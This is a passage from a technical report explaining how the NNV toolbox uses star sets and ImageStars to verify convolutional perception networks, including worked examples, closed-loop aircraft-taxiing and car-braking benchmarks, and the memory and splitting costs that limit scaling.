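# Verifying convolutional perception: NNV and closed-loop safety proofs with camera input

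## What would it mean to prove a camera-guided system safe?

In neural network verification, a branch of computer science, researchers prove statements about every output a neural network can give for a range of inputs. One program they use is NNV (neural network verification tool), which can check both networks on their own and machines that a network controls.

In a camera-guided system, a network turns each camera picture into an estimate or a command, the vehicle moves, and the move changes the next picture. Proving the system safe means showing that no permitted starting position can lead to an accident, whatever pictures the camera could deliver along the way.

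### What a convolutional network computes

A neural network passes numbers through a chain of layers. In the standard form (Liu, Strong and colleagues, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, 2019), a layer computes σ(Wx + b). It multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and then applies a simple nonlinear function σ. The usual σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

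A convolutional layer is a version of this for images. A small grid of weights, the filter, slides across the picture. At each stop, the layer multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The stride is the number of pixels between stops. Each filter produces its own output image, called a channel, and a layer usually has many filters. Convolution uses only multiplication and addition, so one could write it as a large matrix W that is mostly zeros. Verification methods handle convolution well but have difficulty with the ReLUs.

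Pooling layers shrink an image by replacing each small block of pixels with its average or maximum. As Liu and colleagues point out, the maximum can be written in terms of ReLU, since max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y. Fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, usually come last and reduce the image to a few numbers.

Two small networks come up repeatedly in this report. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained one to locate an aircraft on a taxiway from an 8×16-pixel greyscale image. Its convolutional layer has eight 8×8 filters with a stride of 8. Each filter fits in only two positions, so the layer outputs 16 numbers. Two fully connected layers of eight neurons each follow, bringing the total to 32 ReLUs.

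The other network, from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024), estimates the distance to an obstacle from a 32×32 frame. It has four convolutional layers with 3×3 filters and a stride of 2, which shrink the frame to 16, 8, 4 and finally 2 pixels a side while the number of channels grows from 16 to 128. A fully connected layer then outputs the distance as a single number. These layer sizes give 7,680 ReLUs in total. Both networks only perceive, turning an image into an estimate that another component uses to decide what to do. Neither uses pooling, because the stride already reduces the image size.

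### Why tests run out, and what replaces them

People usually gain trust in a network by testing it on many inputs. But an 8×16 image with 256 grey levels per pixel can take 2^1024 forms, more than 10^308, so no test campaign can cover a noticeable share of them. An experiment by Julian and colleagues suggests that random samples can't be relied on to find the problems.

They first simulated 400 random taxi runs under four cloud conditions. After 20 seconds the aircraft was never more than about 1 metre off the centreline. Then they disturbed the images, changing each pixel by at most 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they drew 5,000 random disturbances at each step and used the one with the largest effect, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centre. When they instead used a verification tool to find disturbances within the same limit and a search algorithm to order them, the aircraft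 left the taxiway after 21 steps, more than 10 metres off centre. The sequence first nudged the aircraft to the right and then swung it hard left, across the centreline in the gap between two painted dashes. The same strategy failed from starting points where the crossing fell on a dash, so random sampling is unlikely to find such a specific sequence.

A search of this kind is still a test, though a clever one. It found no failure with disturbances of 0.027, but that alone doesn't prove that none exists.

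A proof has to deal with all inputs at once, and it does so with sets. For a set of inputs X and a network f, the reachable set is the set of all outputs that can arise:

f(X) = { f(x) : x ∈ X }

If f(X) contains no unsafe outputs, the network is safe for every input in X, including inputs nobody tested. f(X) usually takes too much computation to find exactly, so most tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains all of f(X) and possibly more. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe outputs, neither does f(X).

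A toy example shows the price. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is simply the absolute value of x. The reachable set is the interval from 0 to 1. A quick method bounds each ReLU separately, finds that each lies between 0 and 1, and adds the bounds to get 0 to 2. The surplus comes from a lost dependency: the two ReLUs can never both be positive. If outputs above 3 are dangerous, the loose interval is good enough for a proof. If danger begins at 1.5, the network is just as safe as before, but the loose interval overlaps the danger zone and the method has to answer "unknown". (NNV keeps track of such dependencies with star sets, which describe a set by a centre, a list of directions and limits on how far one may go along them.)

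A verification tool is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct verdict, with no "unknown" results or false alarms. The interval method in the toy example is sound but not complete. Some authors apply these words to the encoding that describes a network instead of to the tool. In the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), an encoding is sound if it captures every behaviour of the network and complete if it adds no others.

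Soundness is essential for safety, but completeness takes a lot of computation. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) notes that verifying deep networks is NP-complete. In practice, the time every known exact method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Even a soundness guarantee is limited, because it usually applies to the network computed with exact real numbers, while the computer in the vehicle rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a network whose deployed version flips its classes in an adversarial environment. Most work on camera-guided systems sets this problem aside, but in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) state that they compute their bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and do not claim soundness against rounding errors inside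 the software library they use.

### From one image to a moving vehicle

Most proofs about image networks are open-loop, meaning that they cover only the network. They typically establish local robustness, which means that if no pixel of a given image changes by more than ε, the network's answer stays the same (or nearly the same, if the answer is a number). This does not settle whether a vehicle is safe. An error of half a metre in the estimated position hardly matters in the middle of a runway but may matter a great deal at its edge, and small errors can add up over many steps or cancel out. Julian and colleagues likewise note that robustness alone cannot determine how large a disturbance the system can tolerate.

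Closed-loop verification treats network, sensor and vehicle together, acting on each other over time. The vehicle is the plant, the physical system under control, and plant and network together form a neural network control system (NNCS). Akinwande and colleagues write one step of the loop in a single line. Leaving out a disturbance term that is zero in both examples below, it reads

s′ = s + δ · ( F(s) + B · u( h(s, ξ) ) )

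The state s holds the few numbers that matter for the motion, such as position and speed. The sensor h turns the state s into an image, given ξ, which stands for everything else that affects the image, such as sunlight, weather or the colour of the car ahead. The controller u, which contains the network, maps the image to an action. F describes how the state changes by itself, B describes which parts of the state the action drives, and δ is the length of the time step. s′ is the next state, from which the camera takes its next image.

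The reachable set is now a set of states that changes with time. It begins as the set I of permitted starting states. Each step applies the formula to every state in the current set, paired with every ξ in a set Ξ of admissible conditions, and the results form the next set. Let R(t) be the set after t steps from I, and R(t, s) the set after t steps from the single state s. Safety up to a horizon of T steps means that two properties hold.

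The avoid property requires that no run enters the unsafe set A, that is, R(t) ∩ A = ∅ for every t from 0 to T.

The reach property requires every run to arrive in a goal set G. Formally, for every s in I there is a t between 0 and T with R(t, s) ⊆ G. The formula is slightly stricter than the verbal definition because it requires all runs from the same start to be in G at the same step, however the weather affects the images.

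Over-approximation works here as it did for a single network. If a set containing R(t) avoids A, then R(t) does too. But each step starts from the previous step's result, so any excess carries into the next computation and tends to grow. The formula also lets ξ take a new value at every step, so noon could turn to dusk between two frames. The proof is still sound because it covers the real image sequences, but covering unrealistic ones as well can make a safe system harder to prove safe.

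### An aircraft on a runway and a car behind an obstacle

Two systems serve as test cases in much of this research. Akinwande and colleagues give full definitions of both.

The first is an aircraft that taxis along a runway. It goes back to TaxiNet, a network from Boeing, which *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes: a camera on the right wing faces forward, the network estimates where the aircraft is, and a handwritten controller steers. Later work uses the small network by Julian and colleagues and a Cessna in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The state consists of the cross-track position p, the distance in metres from the centreline, and the heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds:

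p′ = p + 0.05 · v · sin θ

θ′ = θ + 0.05 · (v/L) · tan φ

The speed v is 5 m/s and the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 m. The steering angle is φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂, where p̂ and θ̂ are the network's estimates of p and θ. The controller recomputes φ once a second and holds it constant in between. The coefficients only make sense with angles in degrees, although Akinwande and colleagues list θ in radians. With degrees, an aircraft 5 m off centre and parallel to the runway gets a steering angle of −3.7°, which turns it by about 3.7° in a second. A steering angle of 3.7 radians would be more than half a turn.

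Julian and colleagues reduce the camera's 200×360 colour image to 8×16 grey pixels. They crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose, convert the rest to 128×256 grey pixels, divide the result into 128 squares and keep only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each. The runway markings are bright, so they remain visible. A final shift sets the average brightness to 0.5, which removes part of the effect of changing light. The aircraft's distance along the runway can still vary at a fixed p and θ, and it affects whether a centreline dash is in view. In this example, ξ stands for factors like this one.

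The aircraft may start anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°. The only requirement is that it stay on the runway for 16 seconds, so any state with |p| greater than 10 m is unsafe.

In the second system a car approaches a stationary obstacle and has to stop in time. The state is the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v:

d′ = d − 0.05 · v

v′ = v − 0.05 · (2.53 + 5.40 u)

The braking command u lies between 0 and 1, so the car decelerates at 2.53 m/s² without braking and at 7.93 m/s² with full braking. (Cai and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark, give the same law in scaled units.) A front camera in the driving simulator CARLA supplies frames of 32×32 pixels, grey or colour, and ξ covers lighting and weather. The perception network estimates the distance d from the frame. A second network, with layers of 400 and 300 ReLUs, computes u from this estimate and the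 true speed. The proof therefore assumes that the speed reading is exact and covers only errors in the distance estimate.

The car starts at a distance d of 0 to 60 m from the obstacle, with a speed v of up to 30 m/s. The unsafe set is d ≤ 0 and the goal is v ≤ 0. The horizon of 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, is just long enough for a car at 30 m/s to come to rest without braking. Every run therefore reaches the goal speed, so the only open question is whether the car hits the obstacle first.

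In both examples, no proof can succeed for all starting states, however good the network is. An aircraft at the edge of the runway with its nose pointing 10° outwards is over the line after one step. A car at 30 m/s needs about 57 m to stop with full braking, and under these equations a collision is unavoidable from almost a third of the permitted combinations of distance and speed. Researchers therefore try to map the starting states by dividing them into small cells and marking each one as proved safe, shown to be unsafe, or undecided. A better method leaves fewer cells undecided.

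### Two questions

Such a map first requires a tool that can handle the network. The taxiing network has 32 ReLUs and the braking network has thousands, and a closed-loop proof has to push sets through them repeatedly, carrying the surplus from each step into the next. Cai and colleagues note that the networks in a 2023 competition for closed-loop verification tools generally had a few dozen neurons and at most six layers.

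The other difficulty is defining which images may occur. The equations for p, θ, d and v fit on a few lines, but there is no such equation for h. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, observe that one would have to define, pixel by pixel, all images that look like a runway. Cai and colleagues find no way to make the requirement "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead are predicted as such" precise, since the image also depends on the car's appearance, the weather and whatever else is on the road. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, call the missing link between states and images a central challenge for the field. Researchers get around it by replacing h with a camera surrogate, a mathematical or learned model that maps states to images. The proof then holds for the surrogate, and it holds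 for the real vehicle only as far as the surrogate can produce the images that the real camera will take.

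## How does NNV compute what a convolutional network can output?

Hoang-Dung Tran, Taylor Johnson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University released NNV in 2020 as an open-source MATLAB toolbox. It now handles 48 types of layer, according to *NNV*, the documentation home page from VeriVITAL, the research group that develops the toolbox. An ordinary convolutional network uses only about half a dozen of these types.

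NNV passes a set of images X through the network one layer at a time. The last layer outputs the reachable set f(X) or an over-approximation of it. The sets usually have infinitely many members, so NNV has to store a finite description of each one. This description must also be easy to update at every layer, because a deep network has many layers.

### Why star sets replaced polyhedra

Earlier programs of this kind stored a polyhedron, the set of all points x that satisfy a list of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b. A polyhedron stored this way can be hard to update when a layer multiplies its points by a weight matrix. For example, if a layer outputs only the sum of two inputs, the program has to eliminate the inputs from the inequalities to get inequalities for the sum, and the list can grow with every variable it eliminates. Storing the corners instead doesn't help, because a box in n dimensions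 has 2^n corners, or about 3 × 10^38 for the 128 pixels of the small taxiing network.

*Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) replaced polyhedra with star sets. Its exact analysis ran more than 70 times faster than the polyhedron version on a family of small networks for avoiding mid-air collisions.

A star set has the form

Θ = { c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m : Pα ≤ q }

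Here c is the centre point, and v₁ to v_m are directions called generators. The coefficients α₁ to α_m set how far to move in each direction. The matrix P and the vector q define the constraints on the coefficients, and each row of Pα ≤ q is one linear inequality.

Star sets can describe everything that bounded polyhedra can. To convert a polyhedron, one takes c = 0, uses one generator per coordinate and copies A and b into P and q. The advantage is that the inequalities now restrict the coefficients and no longer the points themselves. When a layer computes Wx + b, every point of the star set becomes

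(Wc + b) + α₁Wv₁ + … + α_m Wv_m

The result is another star set with a new centre and new generators but the same P and q. The program has no variables to eliminate and needs only m + 1 matrix multiplications.

A zonotope is a star set in which each coefficient can vary independently between −1 and 1. Zonotopes are faster to work with than general star sets but less precise, because they cannot represent constraints between coefficients, such as α₂ ≤ α₁.

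*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) adapts star sets to images. In an ImageStar, the centre c and the generators v_i are images, each with a height, a width and a number of channels. The coefficients and constraints work exactly as they do in a star set. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one definition for both, in which only the shape of c and v_i differs.

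The generators determine which images belong to the set. Local robustness with a bound ε takes one generator per pixel value, each an image with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the constraints −ε ≤ α_i ≤ ε. That makes 128 generators for the taxiing network and 1,024 for a grey frame of the braking network. If all pixels can only brighten or darken by the same amount, one generator is enough, an image full of ones. The number of generators therefore depends on how many independent ways the picture can vary, not directly on its size.

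An ImageStar can enclose some natural sets of images but cannot represent them exactly. For example, when a camera turns by one degree, edges move across the picture, and the images along the way generally do not lie on a straight line between the first and the last.

### Layers that keep the set exact

Convolution, average pooling, batch normalisation and fully connected layers are all affine, meaning they multiply their inputs by fixed numbers, add up the products and add a constant. The calculation with Wx + b above therefore applies to all of them. NNV applies the layer to the centre with the bias and to each generator without it, and leaves the constraints unchanged. Apart from rounding, the result is the layer's exact reachable set.

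In a convolutional layer, this means sliding the same filters over m + 1 images. Multiplying by the equivalent matrix would also work, but VeriVITAL's *ImageStar & VolumeStar* advises against it because it takes far more computation. For grey frames, the matrix for the braking network's first layer would have 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, or about 4.2 million entries, while the layer's 16 filters have 144 weights in total.

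Average pooling has no bias, so NNV simply averages the blocks of every image in the description. A batch normalisation layer rescales each channel with numbers that stay fixed after training:

y = g · (x − μ) / √(σ² + τ) + b

The mean μ and the variance σ² come from the training data, g and b are learned, and τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. NNV applies the whole formula to the centre but multiplies the generators only by g/√(σ² + τ). A fully connected layer flattens the images and multiplies them by its weight matrix, and NNV again adds the bias only to the centre.

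For example, the rule can be applied to a 3×3 image in which only the middle pixel is uncertain. Its value is 1 + α, where α lies between −1 and 1. The layer has one 2×2 filter, a stride of 1 and a bias of −1.

```
image                 filter

1     1     0          1   −1
0    1+α    1          0    2
1     0     2
```

The centre is this image with α = 0, and the single generator is an image with a 1 in the middle and zeros elsewhere. The filter fits in four positions. In the top left one it gives 1·1 − 1·1 + 0·0 + 2·(1 + α) − 1, which is 1 + 2α. All four results are:

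```
1+2α      2
−2−α     3+α
```

NNV gets the same result by convolving the centre and the generator separately. The convolution with bias turns the centre into an image with rows (1, 2) and (−2, 3), and the convolution without bias turns the generator into one with rows (2, 0) and (−1, 1). The second convolution must leave out the bias, because otherwise the top left entry of the generator would be 1 instead of 2. The computed range would then be 0 to 2, although the layer can produce anything from −1 to 3, so the analysis would miss real outputs and be unsound.

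### Two ways through a ReLU

The four results pass through a ReLU, which NNV handles one pixel at a time. (After the first layer, a "pixel" is a neuron's output.) The top right value is always 2 and the bottom right value lies between 2 and 4. Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The bottom left value lies between −3 and −1, so the ReLU replaces it with zero, and NNV sets that pixel to zero in the centre and in the generator.

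Only the top left neuron causes difficulty. It is called unstable because its input x = 1 + 2α ranges from −1 to 3, so whether the ReLU changes that input depends on α.

NNV's exact method splits the set at the point where x changes sign, which is α = −1/2. The result is two ImageStars:

```
α from −1/2 to 1          α from −1 to −1/2

1+2α      2               0       2
0        3+α              0      3+α
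```

To apply the ReLU to a pixel x, NNV makes two copies of the star set. To one it adds the inequality x ≥ 0, written in terms of the coefficients. To the other it adds x ≤ 0 and sets the pixel to zero in the centre and all generators. The ReLU is affine on each half, so together the two sets contain exactly what the layer can output.

Every further unstable neuron can split each of these sets again, so N neurons can lead to 2^N sets. The 32 ReLUs of the taxiing network could therefore produce more than four billion. Tran and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that the actual number is usually far smaller. Many neurons are stable, and many combinations of signs contradict each other, leaving empty sets that the program can drop. The remaining sets are independent, so several processor cores can work on them in parallel.

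The approximate method keeps a single set. For each unstable neuron with an input x between l and u, it introduces a new variable y for the output and three inequalities:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The third is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). Together, the three lines form a triangle around the bent graph of the ReLU. In the example, l = −1 and u = 3, so the third inequality becomes

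y ≤ 3(x + 1)/4

Since x = 1 + 2α, this is the same as y ≤ 1.5 + 1.5α. NNV sets the top left pixel to zero in the centre and in the old generator. It then adds a second generator, with coefficient y, that has a 1 in the top left and zeros elsewhere. Only the inequalities now connect y to α.

The approximation is loosest at α = −1/2, where x and the actual output are both 0 but the inequalities allow any y from 0 to 0.75. It is exact at both ends of the range, where the triangle narrows to a point.

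Other methods enclose the same graph in different shapes. DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, encloses it in a parallelogram. DeepPoly, which bounds every neuron by one linear function from below and one from above, also uses a triangle, but it can keep only one of the two lower inequalities. The area of each shape is only a rough guide to precision. For an input between −1 and 3, the area is 1.5 for NNV's triangle and 3 for DeepZ's parallelogram. For DeepPoly's triangle, it is 2 if the method keeps y ≥ x and 6 if it keeps y ≥ 0.

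Keeping the inequalities between old and new variables also solves the toy problem of the absolute value. With triangles, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These upper limits add up to 1 for every x, so the star set gives the correct range of 0 to 1, instead of 0 to 2, without any splitting.

### Max pooling

If one pixel of a max pooling block is the largest for all allowed coefficients, NNV copies that pixel from the centre and from every generator, and the result is exact. Otherwise, NNV must again either split the set or approximate the result.

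Tran, Bak and colleagues illustrate the choice with a block that contains the values 4 + α, 3, 2 and 0, where α lies between −2 and 2. Neither 2 nor 0 can be the maximum, because 3 is always larger. Which of 4 + α and 3 is larger depends on whether α is above or below −1. The exact method therefore splits the set in two, one with α ≥ −1, where the output is 4 + α, and one with α ≤ −1, where it is 3. A block of four pixels can split a set into as many as four parts, and the splits multiply when several blocks have more than one possible maximum.

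The approximate method introduces a new variable z for the output, with the constraints z ≥ 4 + α, z ≥ 3 and z ≤ 6, where 6 is the highest value that any pixel in the block can reach. This upper bound is cruder than the sloping line of the ReLU triangle. At α = −2 the real maximum is 3, but z can be as large as 6. The identity from Liu and colleagues, which expresses a maximum through a ReLU, would give a tighter bound. It rewrites max(4 + α, 3) as ReLU(1 + α) + 3, and the triangle for this ReLU forces the result to be exactly 3 at α = −2.

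In the hand-worked example, a 2×2 max pooling layer after the ReLU would output the largest of y, 2, 0 and 3 + α. This is always 3 + α, so no split is necessary. The value 3 + α is never below 2, so it is at least as large as both constants. The ranges of y (0 to 3) and 3 + α (2 to 4) overlap, so showing that 3 + α is also larger than y requires the bound y ≤ 1.5 + 1.5α. With this bound, the difference y − (3 + α) is at most −1.5 + 0.5α, which never exceeds −1.

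### Where NNV solves linear programs

The last calculation was a small linear program, the problem of making a linear expression as large or as small as possible under linear inequalities. Reliable solvers for such problems have existed for decades. NNV needs them because the constraints Pα ≤ q describe the permitted coefficients only indirectly. Before it can decide whether a neuron is stable, it has to find the smallest and the largest value of

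x_i = c_i + α₁v₁,ᵢ + … + α_m v_m,ᵢ

over all coefficients that satisfy Pα ≤ q. (The index i picks out one pixel of the centre and of each generator.) That takes two linear programs per neuron.

Convolutional networks have many neurons, so finding their ranges with linear programs is slow. Tran, Bak and colleagues estimate that finding the ranges of all the pixels in a 224×224 ImageStar with 32 channels would take about ten hours, assuming 0.01 seconds per linear program. This is roughly consistent with the arithmetic, since 1.6 million pixels need 3.2 million linear programs, which would take almost nine hours.

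NNV therefore begins with a quick estimate. It finds the smallest and largest value of each coefficient separately, ignoring the inequalities that link coefficients. The resulting range for each pixel may be too wide but is never too narrow. A neuron whose range lies on one side of zero is stable, so NNV solves linear programs only for the others. In max pooling, it uses the estimated ranges to discard pixels that cannot be the largest, then solves linear programs to compare the rest. In the example above, the estimate put y − (3 + α) between −4 and 1, and the linear program lowered the upper limit to −1.

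The estimate can also come from a zonotope drawn around the star set, as in *Verification of piecewise deep neural networks*. In approximate mode, users can set NNV to solve only some of the linear programs, which is faster but gives a larger set.

### From the final set to a verdict

After the last layer, NNV compares the computed set with a property. The user describes unsafe outputs by linear inequalities Gy ≤ g. Every output in the star set has the form y = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, so NNV can insert this expression and obtain inequalities on the coefficients:

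α₁Gv₁ + … + α_m Gv_m ≤ g − Gc

NNV adds the constraints that define an unsafe output to Pα ≤ q and uses a solver to check whether any coefficients α satisfy them all. If none do, the set contains no unsafe output.

When the network is a classifier, NNV needs one such check for each wrong class. To show that a network that recognises the ten digits always recognises a particular 7, NNV has to show that none of the other nine digits' scores can reach the score for 7. A perception network estimates quantities such as distances or positions, and one usually wants to know how far these estimates can range. NNV finds the range of each output number by solving two linear programs, and a closed-loop proof can pass these ranges on to the controller.

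VeriVITAL's *Verification Methods* lists three possible results: safe, unsafe and unknown. If the computed output set overlaps the unsafe region, the exact method proves that the network is unsafe, because that method is complete. The approximate method is sound but not complete, so an overlap leaves the result "unknown". NNV can also try random inputs before it computes any sets, since a single counterexample is enough to prove the network unsafe.

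The exact and approximate methods can give different results on this example. Suppose an output is unsafe if the top left value is at least 0.5 and the bottom right value is at most 2.5. The bottom right value is 3 + α, so the second condition requires α ≤ −1/2. For all these α, the actual top left value is 0. The exact method finds that neither of its two sets overlaps the unsafe region, so it reports that the layer is safe. The approximate set contains the point with α = −1/2 and y = 0.6, which meets both conditions, so the approximate method returns "unknown".

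With a single α and a single unstable neuron, this happens only if the unsafe region combines several conditions, because the triangle is the smallest convex shape around the real outputs and so gives the exact minimum and maximum of any one linear expression. The surplus matters more in deeper networks. NNV computes the ranges for the next ReLU layer from the enlarged set, so they are wider than the real ones. It may then treat stable neurons as unstable, which enlarges the set again.

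The exact method can also find every image that causes an unsafe output, whereas testing can find only individual counterexamples. NNV can trace unsafe outputs back to these images because the coefficients stay the same from the input to the output. If a top left value of 2.5 or more were unsafe, the unsafe outputs would be those with 1 + 2α ≥ 2.5, or α ≥ 0.75. The unsafe inputs would then be exactly the images in which the middle pixel lies between 1.75 and 2.

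### The ImageStar experiments of 2020

Tran, Bak and colleagues tried ImageStars first on networks for handwritten digits and then on much larger networks for photographs. For the digits, they trained three convolutional networks of different sizes on MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28-pixel greyscale images. The networks were 98%, 99.7% and 99.9% accurate.

They selected 100 images that the networks classified correctly and darkened their brightest pixels. Every pixel with a value x of at least d, on a scale from 0 to 255, could take any new value between 0 and δx. They used values of 250, 245 and 240 for d, which affected 15, 21 and 25 pixels per image on average, and values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.015 for δ. This changed the images drastically, since white pixels became almost black, but the set to verify was small. It had one generator for each darkened pixel, and even with the largest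 δ, each of these pixels could only vary between 0 and about 3.8.

The table compares the approximate ImageStar method with DeepPoly in the mildest and the hardest setting. "Proved" is the number of images, out of 100, for which the method proved that the network always gives the right digit.

| Network | d and δ | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved with ImageStars | DeepPoly time | ImageStar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
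| Small | 250, 0.005 | 86 | 87 | 11 s | 16 s |
| Small | 240, 0.015 | 65 | 71 | 54 s | 119 s |
| Medium | 250, 0.005 | 86 | 99 | 214 s | 52 s |
| Medium | 240, 0.015 | 38 | 88 | 3,148 s | 2,462 s |
| Large | 250, 0.005 | 90 | 99 | 917 s | 67 s |
| Large | 240, 0.015 | out of memory | 99 | – | 1,523 s |

The ImageStar method proved more cases than DeepPoly in every setting. It was slower on the small network but faster on the other two. On the large network, it was 16.65 times as fast on average across the settings in which DeepPoly finished.

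The zonotope method proved none of the cases. For one image of a zero, with a larger δ of 0.05, it returned output ranges in the hundreds, while the other two methods found ranges in single digits. It also took 93 seconds for this image, compared with 0.74 for ImageStars and 0.3 for DeepPoly.

These comparisons favour ImageStars more than they should, because Tran, Bak and colleagues rewrote both rival methods inside NNV instead of running the original programs. In an appendix to the extended version of the paper, they compare ImageStars directly with ERAN, the tool from DeepZ's own developers. The test network had four convolutional and two max pooling layers and classified 32×32 colour images from the CIFAR-10 collection, but it got only 48 of 100 images right. This time the disturbance made the brightest pixels slightly brighter, by at most δ on a scale from 0 to 1.

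At a δ of 0.005, both tools proved all 48 cases. At 0.015, ERAN proved 44 and the ImageStar method 46. ERAN's time rose only from 115 to 129 seconds, while the ImageStar method's rose from 78 to 468 seconds. The disturbance and the network differ from those in the MNIST experiment, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, the zonotope method proved 44 of 48 cases here in its original form, so it is clearly more capable than one would conclude from its score of zero on MNIST. ImageStars seem to be more precise than zonotopes, but by a much smaller margin than on MNIST, and the extra precision takes more time. ERAN stayed fast because it solves no linear programs while it builds its sets.

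The best-known result of the paper concerns VGG16 and VGG19, two networks that sort 224×224-pixel colour photographs into 1,000 classes. Tran, Bak and colleagues took 20 photographs of bell peppers and used DeepFool, an attack that searches for a small change that makes a network give the wrong answer. Subtracting the original from the attacked image gives a difference image. The sets to verify then had the form

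original + (l + δ) · difference, with 0 ≤ δ ≤ δ_max

The number l is the fraction of the attack already added to the image. It was 0.96, 0.97 or 0.98, so the images were close to the point where the attack succeeds. The limit δ_max was 10⁻⁷ or 2 × 10⁻⁷.

In ImageStar terms, the centre is original + l · difference, and the difference image is the only generator. The set is therefore a straight line segment, and a single number controls all 150,528 colour values of the photograph. Even if the attack had changed a colour value by the full 255 levels, that value would move by at most 0.00005 of a level along the segment. An ordinary digital image stores whole levels, so the segment can contain at most one image that a camera could produce.

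For these sets, the ImageStar method proved that VGG16 always recognises 17 of the 20 peppers at every setting. For VGG19, it proved all 20 when l was 0.96 or 0.97 and 19 when l was 0.98. The runs took 314 to 339 seconds. DeepPoly proved the same numbers of cases and took about as long in most settings, probably because very few neurons change sign along such a short segment, so the two methods' approximations differ little.

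The experiment shows that NNV can propagate an ImageStar through a network this deep, on pictures this large, which was unusual in 2020. It does not establish local robustness in the usual sense, where every pixel may vary independently by a noticeable amount. Tran, Bak and colleagues suggest, partly from these results, that deep networks may be more robust than shallow ones, but twenty pictures of one vegetable are weak evidence for that.

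Another experiment compared the exact and approximate methods on a single image of a bell pepper. For VGG16, both methods proved robustness in about a minute at every attack level tested, up to 98.999%. For VGG19, with 98% of the attack applied, the exact method showed that the network was not robust and produced an image that it classifies as a strawberry, with a score less than 0.01 above that for bell pepper. The approximate method returned "unknown". At 50% of the attack, both methods proved VGG19 robust, but doubling δ_max from 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ raised the exact method's time from 234 to 1,770 seconds and the approximate method's from 72 to 197 seconds.

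Tran, Bak and colleagues also measured how long each type of layer took. For VGG19 at 50% of the attack and the smaller δ_max, the 16 convolutional layers took 3.5 seconds in total and the three fully connected layers 2.7 seconds. The 18 ReLU layers took 76 seconds and the five max pooling layers 114 seconds, together about 97% of the total time. The ReLU and max pooling layers need linear programs, and they took this long even though the input set had only one generator. The researchers suspected that all such methods, including their own, can handle large networks only if the input set is small.

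## Why do large images and deep networks strain the method?

The 2020 proofs about VGG16 and VGG19 took minutes, even though only one number could vary. When every pixel can vary, the generators fill the computer's memory, the exact method produces too many sets, the number of linear programs grows, and the approximate method can overestimate the range of possible outputs so much that it proves nothing.

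### Memory for the generators

Each generator has one number for each output of the current layer. If NNV stores all of these numbers, including zeros, m generators for a layer with n outputs take 8mn bytes in double precision.

For the taxiing network this is trivial. It has 128 pixels and its convolutional layer has 16 outputs, so the generators take 16 kilobytes. A grey frame of the braking network needs 1,024 generators with 4,096 numbers each after the first layer, or 34 megabytes. VGG16 reads photographs with 150,528 colour values, and its first layer outputs 64 channels of 224×224, or 3,211,264 values:

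150,528 × 3,211,264 × 8 bytes ≈ 3.9 terabytes

That is about 60 times the memory of the 64-gigabyte computer on which Tumlin and colleagues tested NNV3.

Most of the increase in memory over the braking network comes from the size of the image. A 224×224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32×32 image. The number of generators and the length of each one both grow by this factor, so the memory grows by a factor of 49², or 2,401. The remaining factor of 48 comes from colour, more filters and a smaller stride. A four-frame video clip has four times as many pixels as a single frame, so its generators take about 16 times as much memory.

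The approximate method saves time by keeping a single set, but it doesn't necessarily save memory, because it adds a generator for every unstable neuron. Tran and colleagues calculate that just 100 unstable neurons in the first ReLU layer of VGG19 add about 2.4 gigabytes.

### Splitting

The exact method adds no generators, but k unstable neurons can produce up to 2^k sets. How close the number comes to this limit depends on the generators. Within one layer, each unstable neuron cuts the set along the line, plane or higher-dimensional plane where its input is zero. A set with one generator is a line segment, and k cuts divide a segment into at most k + 1 pieces. With m generators, the maximum is

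C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, m)

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the k neurons. For 20 unstable neurons this gives 21 pieces with one generator and 211 with two. Only with 20 or more generators can all 1,048,576 combinations occur. Later layers can cut each piece again, so even a segment may end up in many pieces.

In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2025) counted the sets for some of the small networks for avoiding mid-air collisions. StarV is a newer Python tool that also uses star sets. One query produced 376,352 output sets and took 1,287 seconds on 16 processor cores, while two others produced only 500 and 471. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to how many sets a particular query will produce.

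Tumlin and colleagues ran NNV3 on 40 queries about networks of this family, with a limit of 15 minutes per query. The exact method proved 17 and ran out of time on another 17. The approximate method finished every query, in less than a second on average, and proved 19 but left 15 undecided.

### Linear programs that grow with every layer

In the approximate method, the variable and three inequalities that each unstable neuron adds make every later linear program larger.

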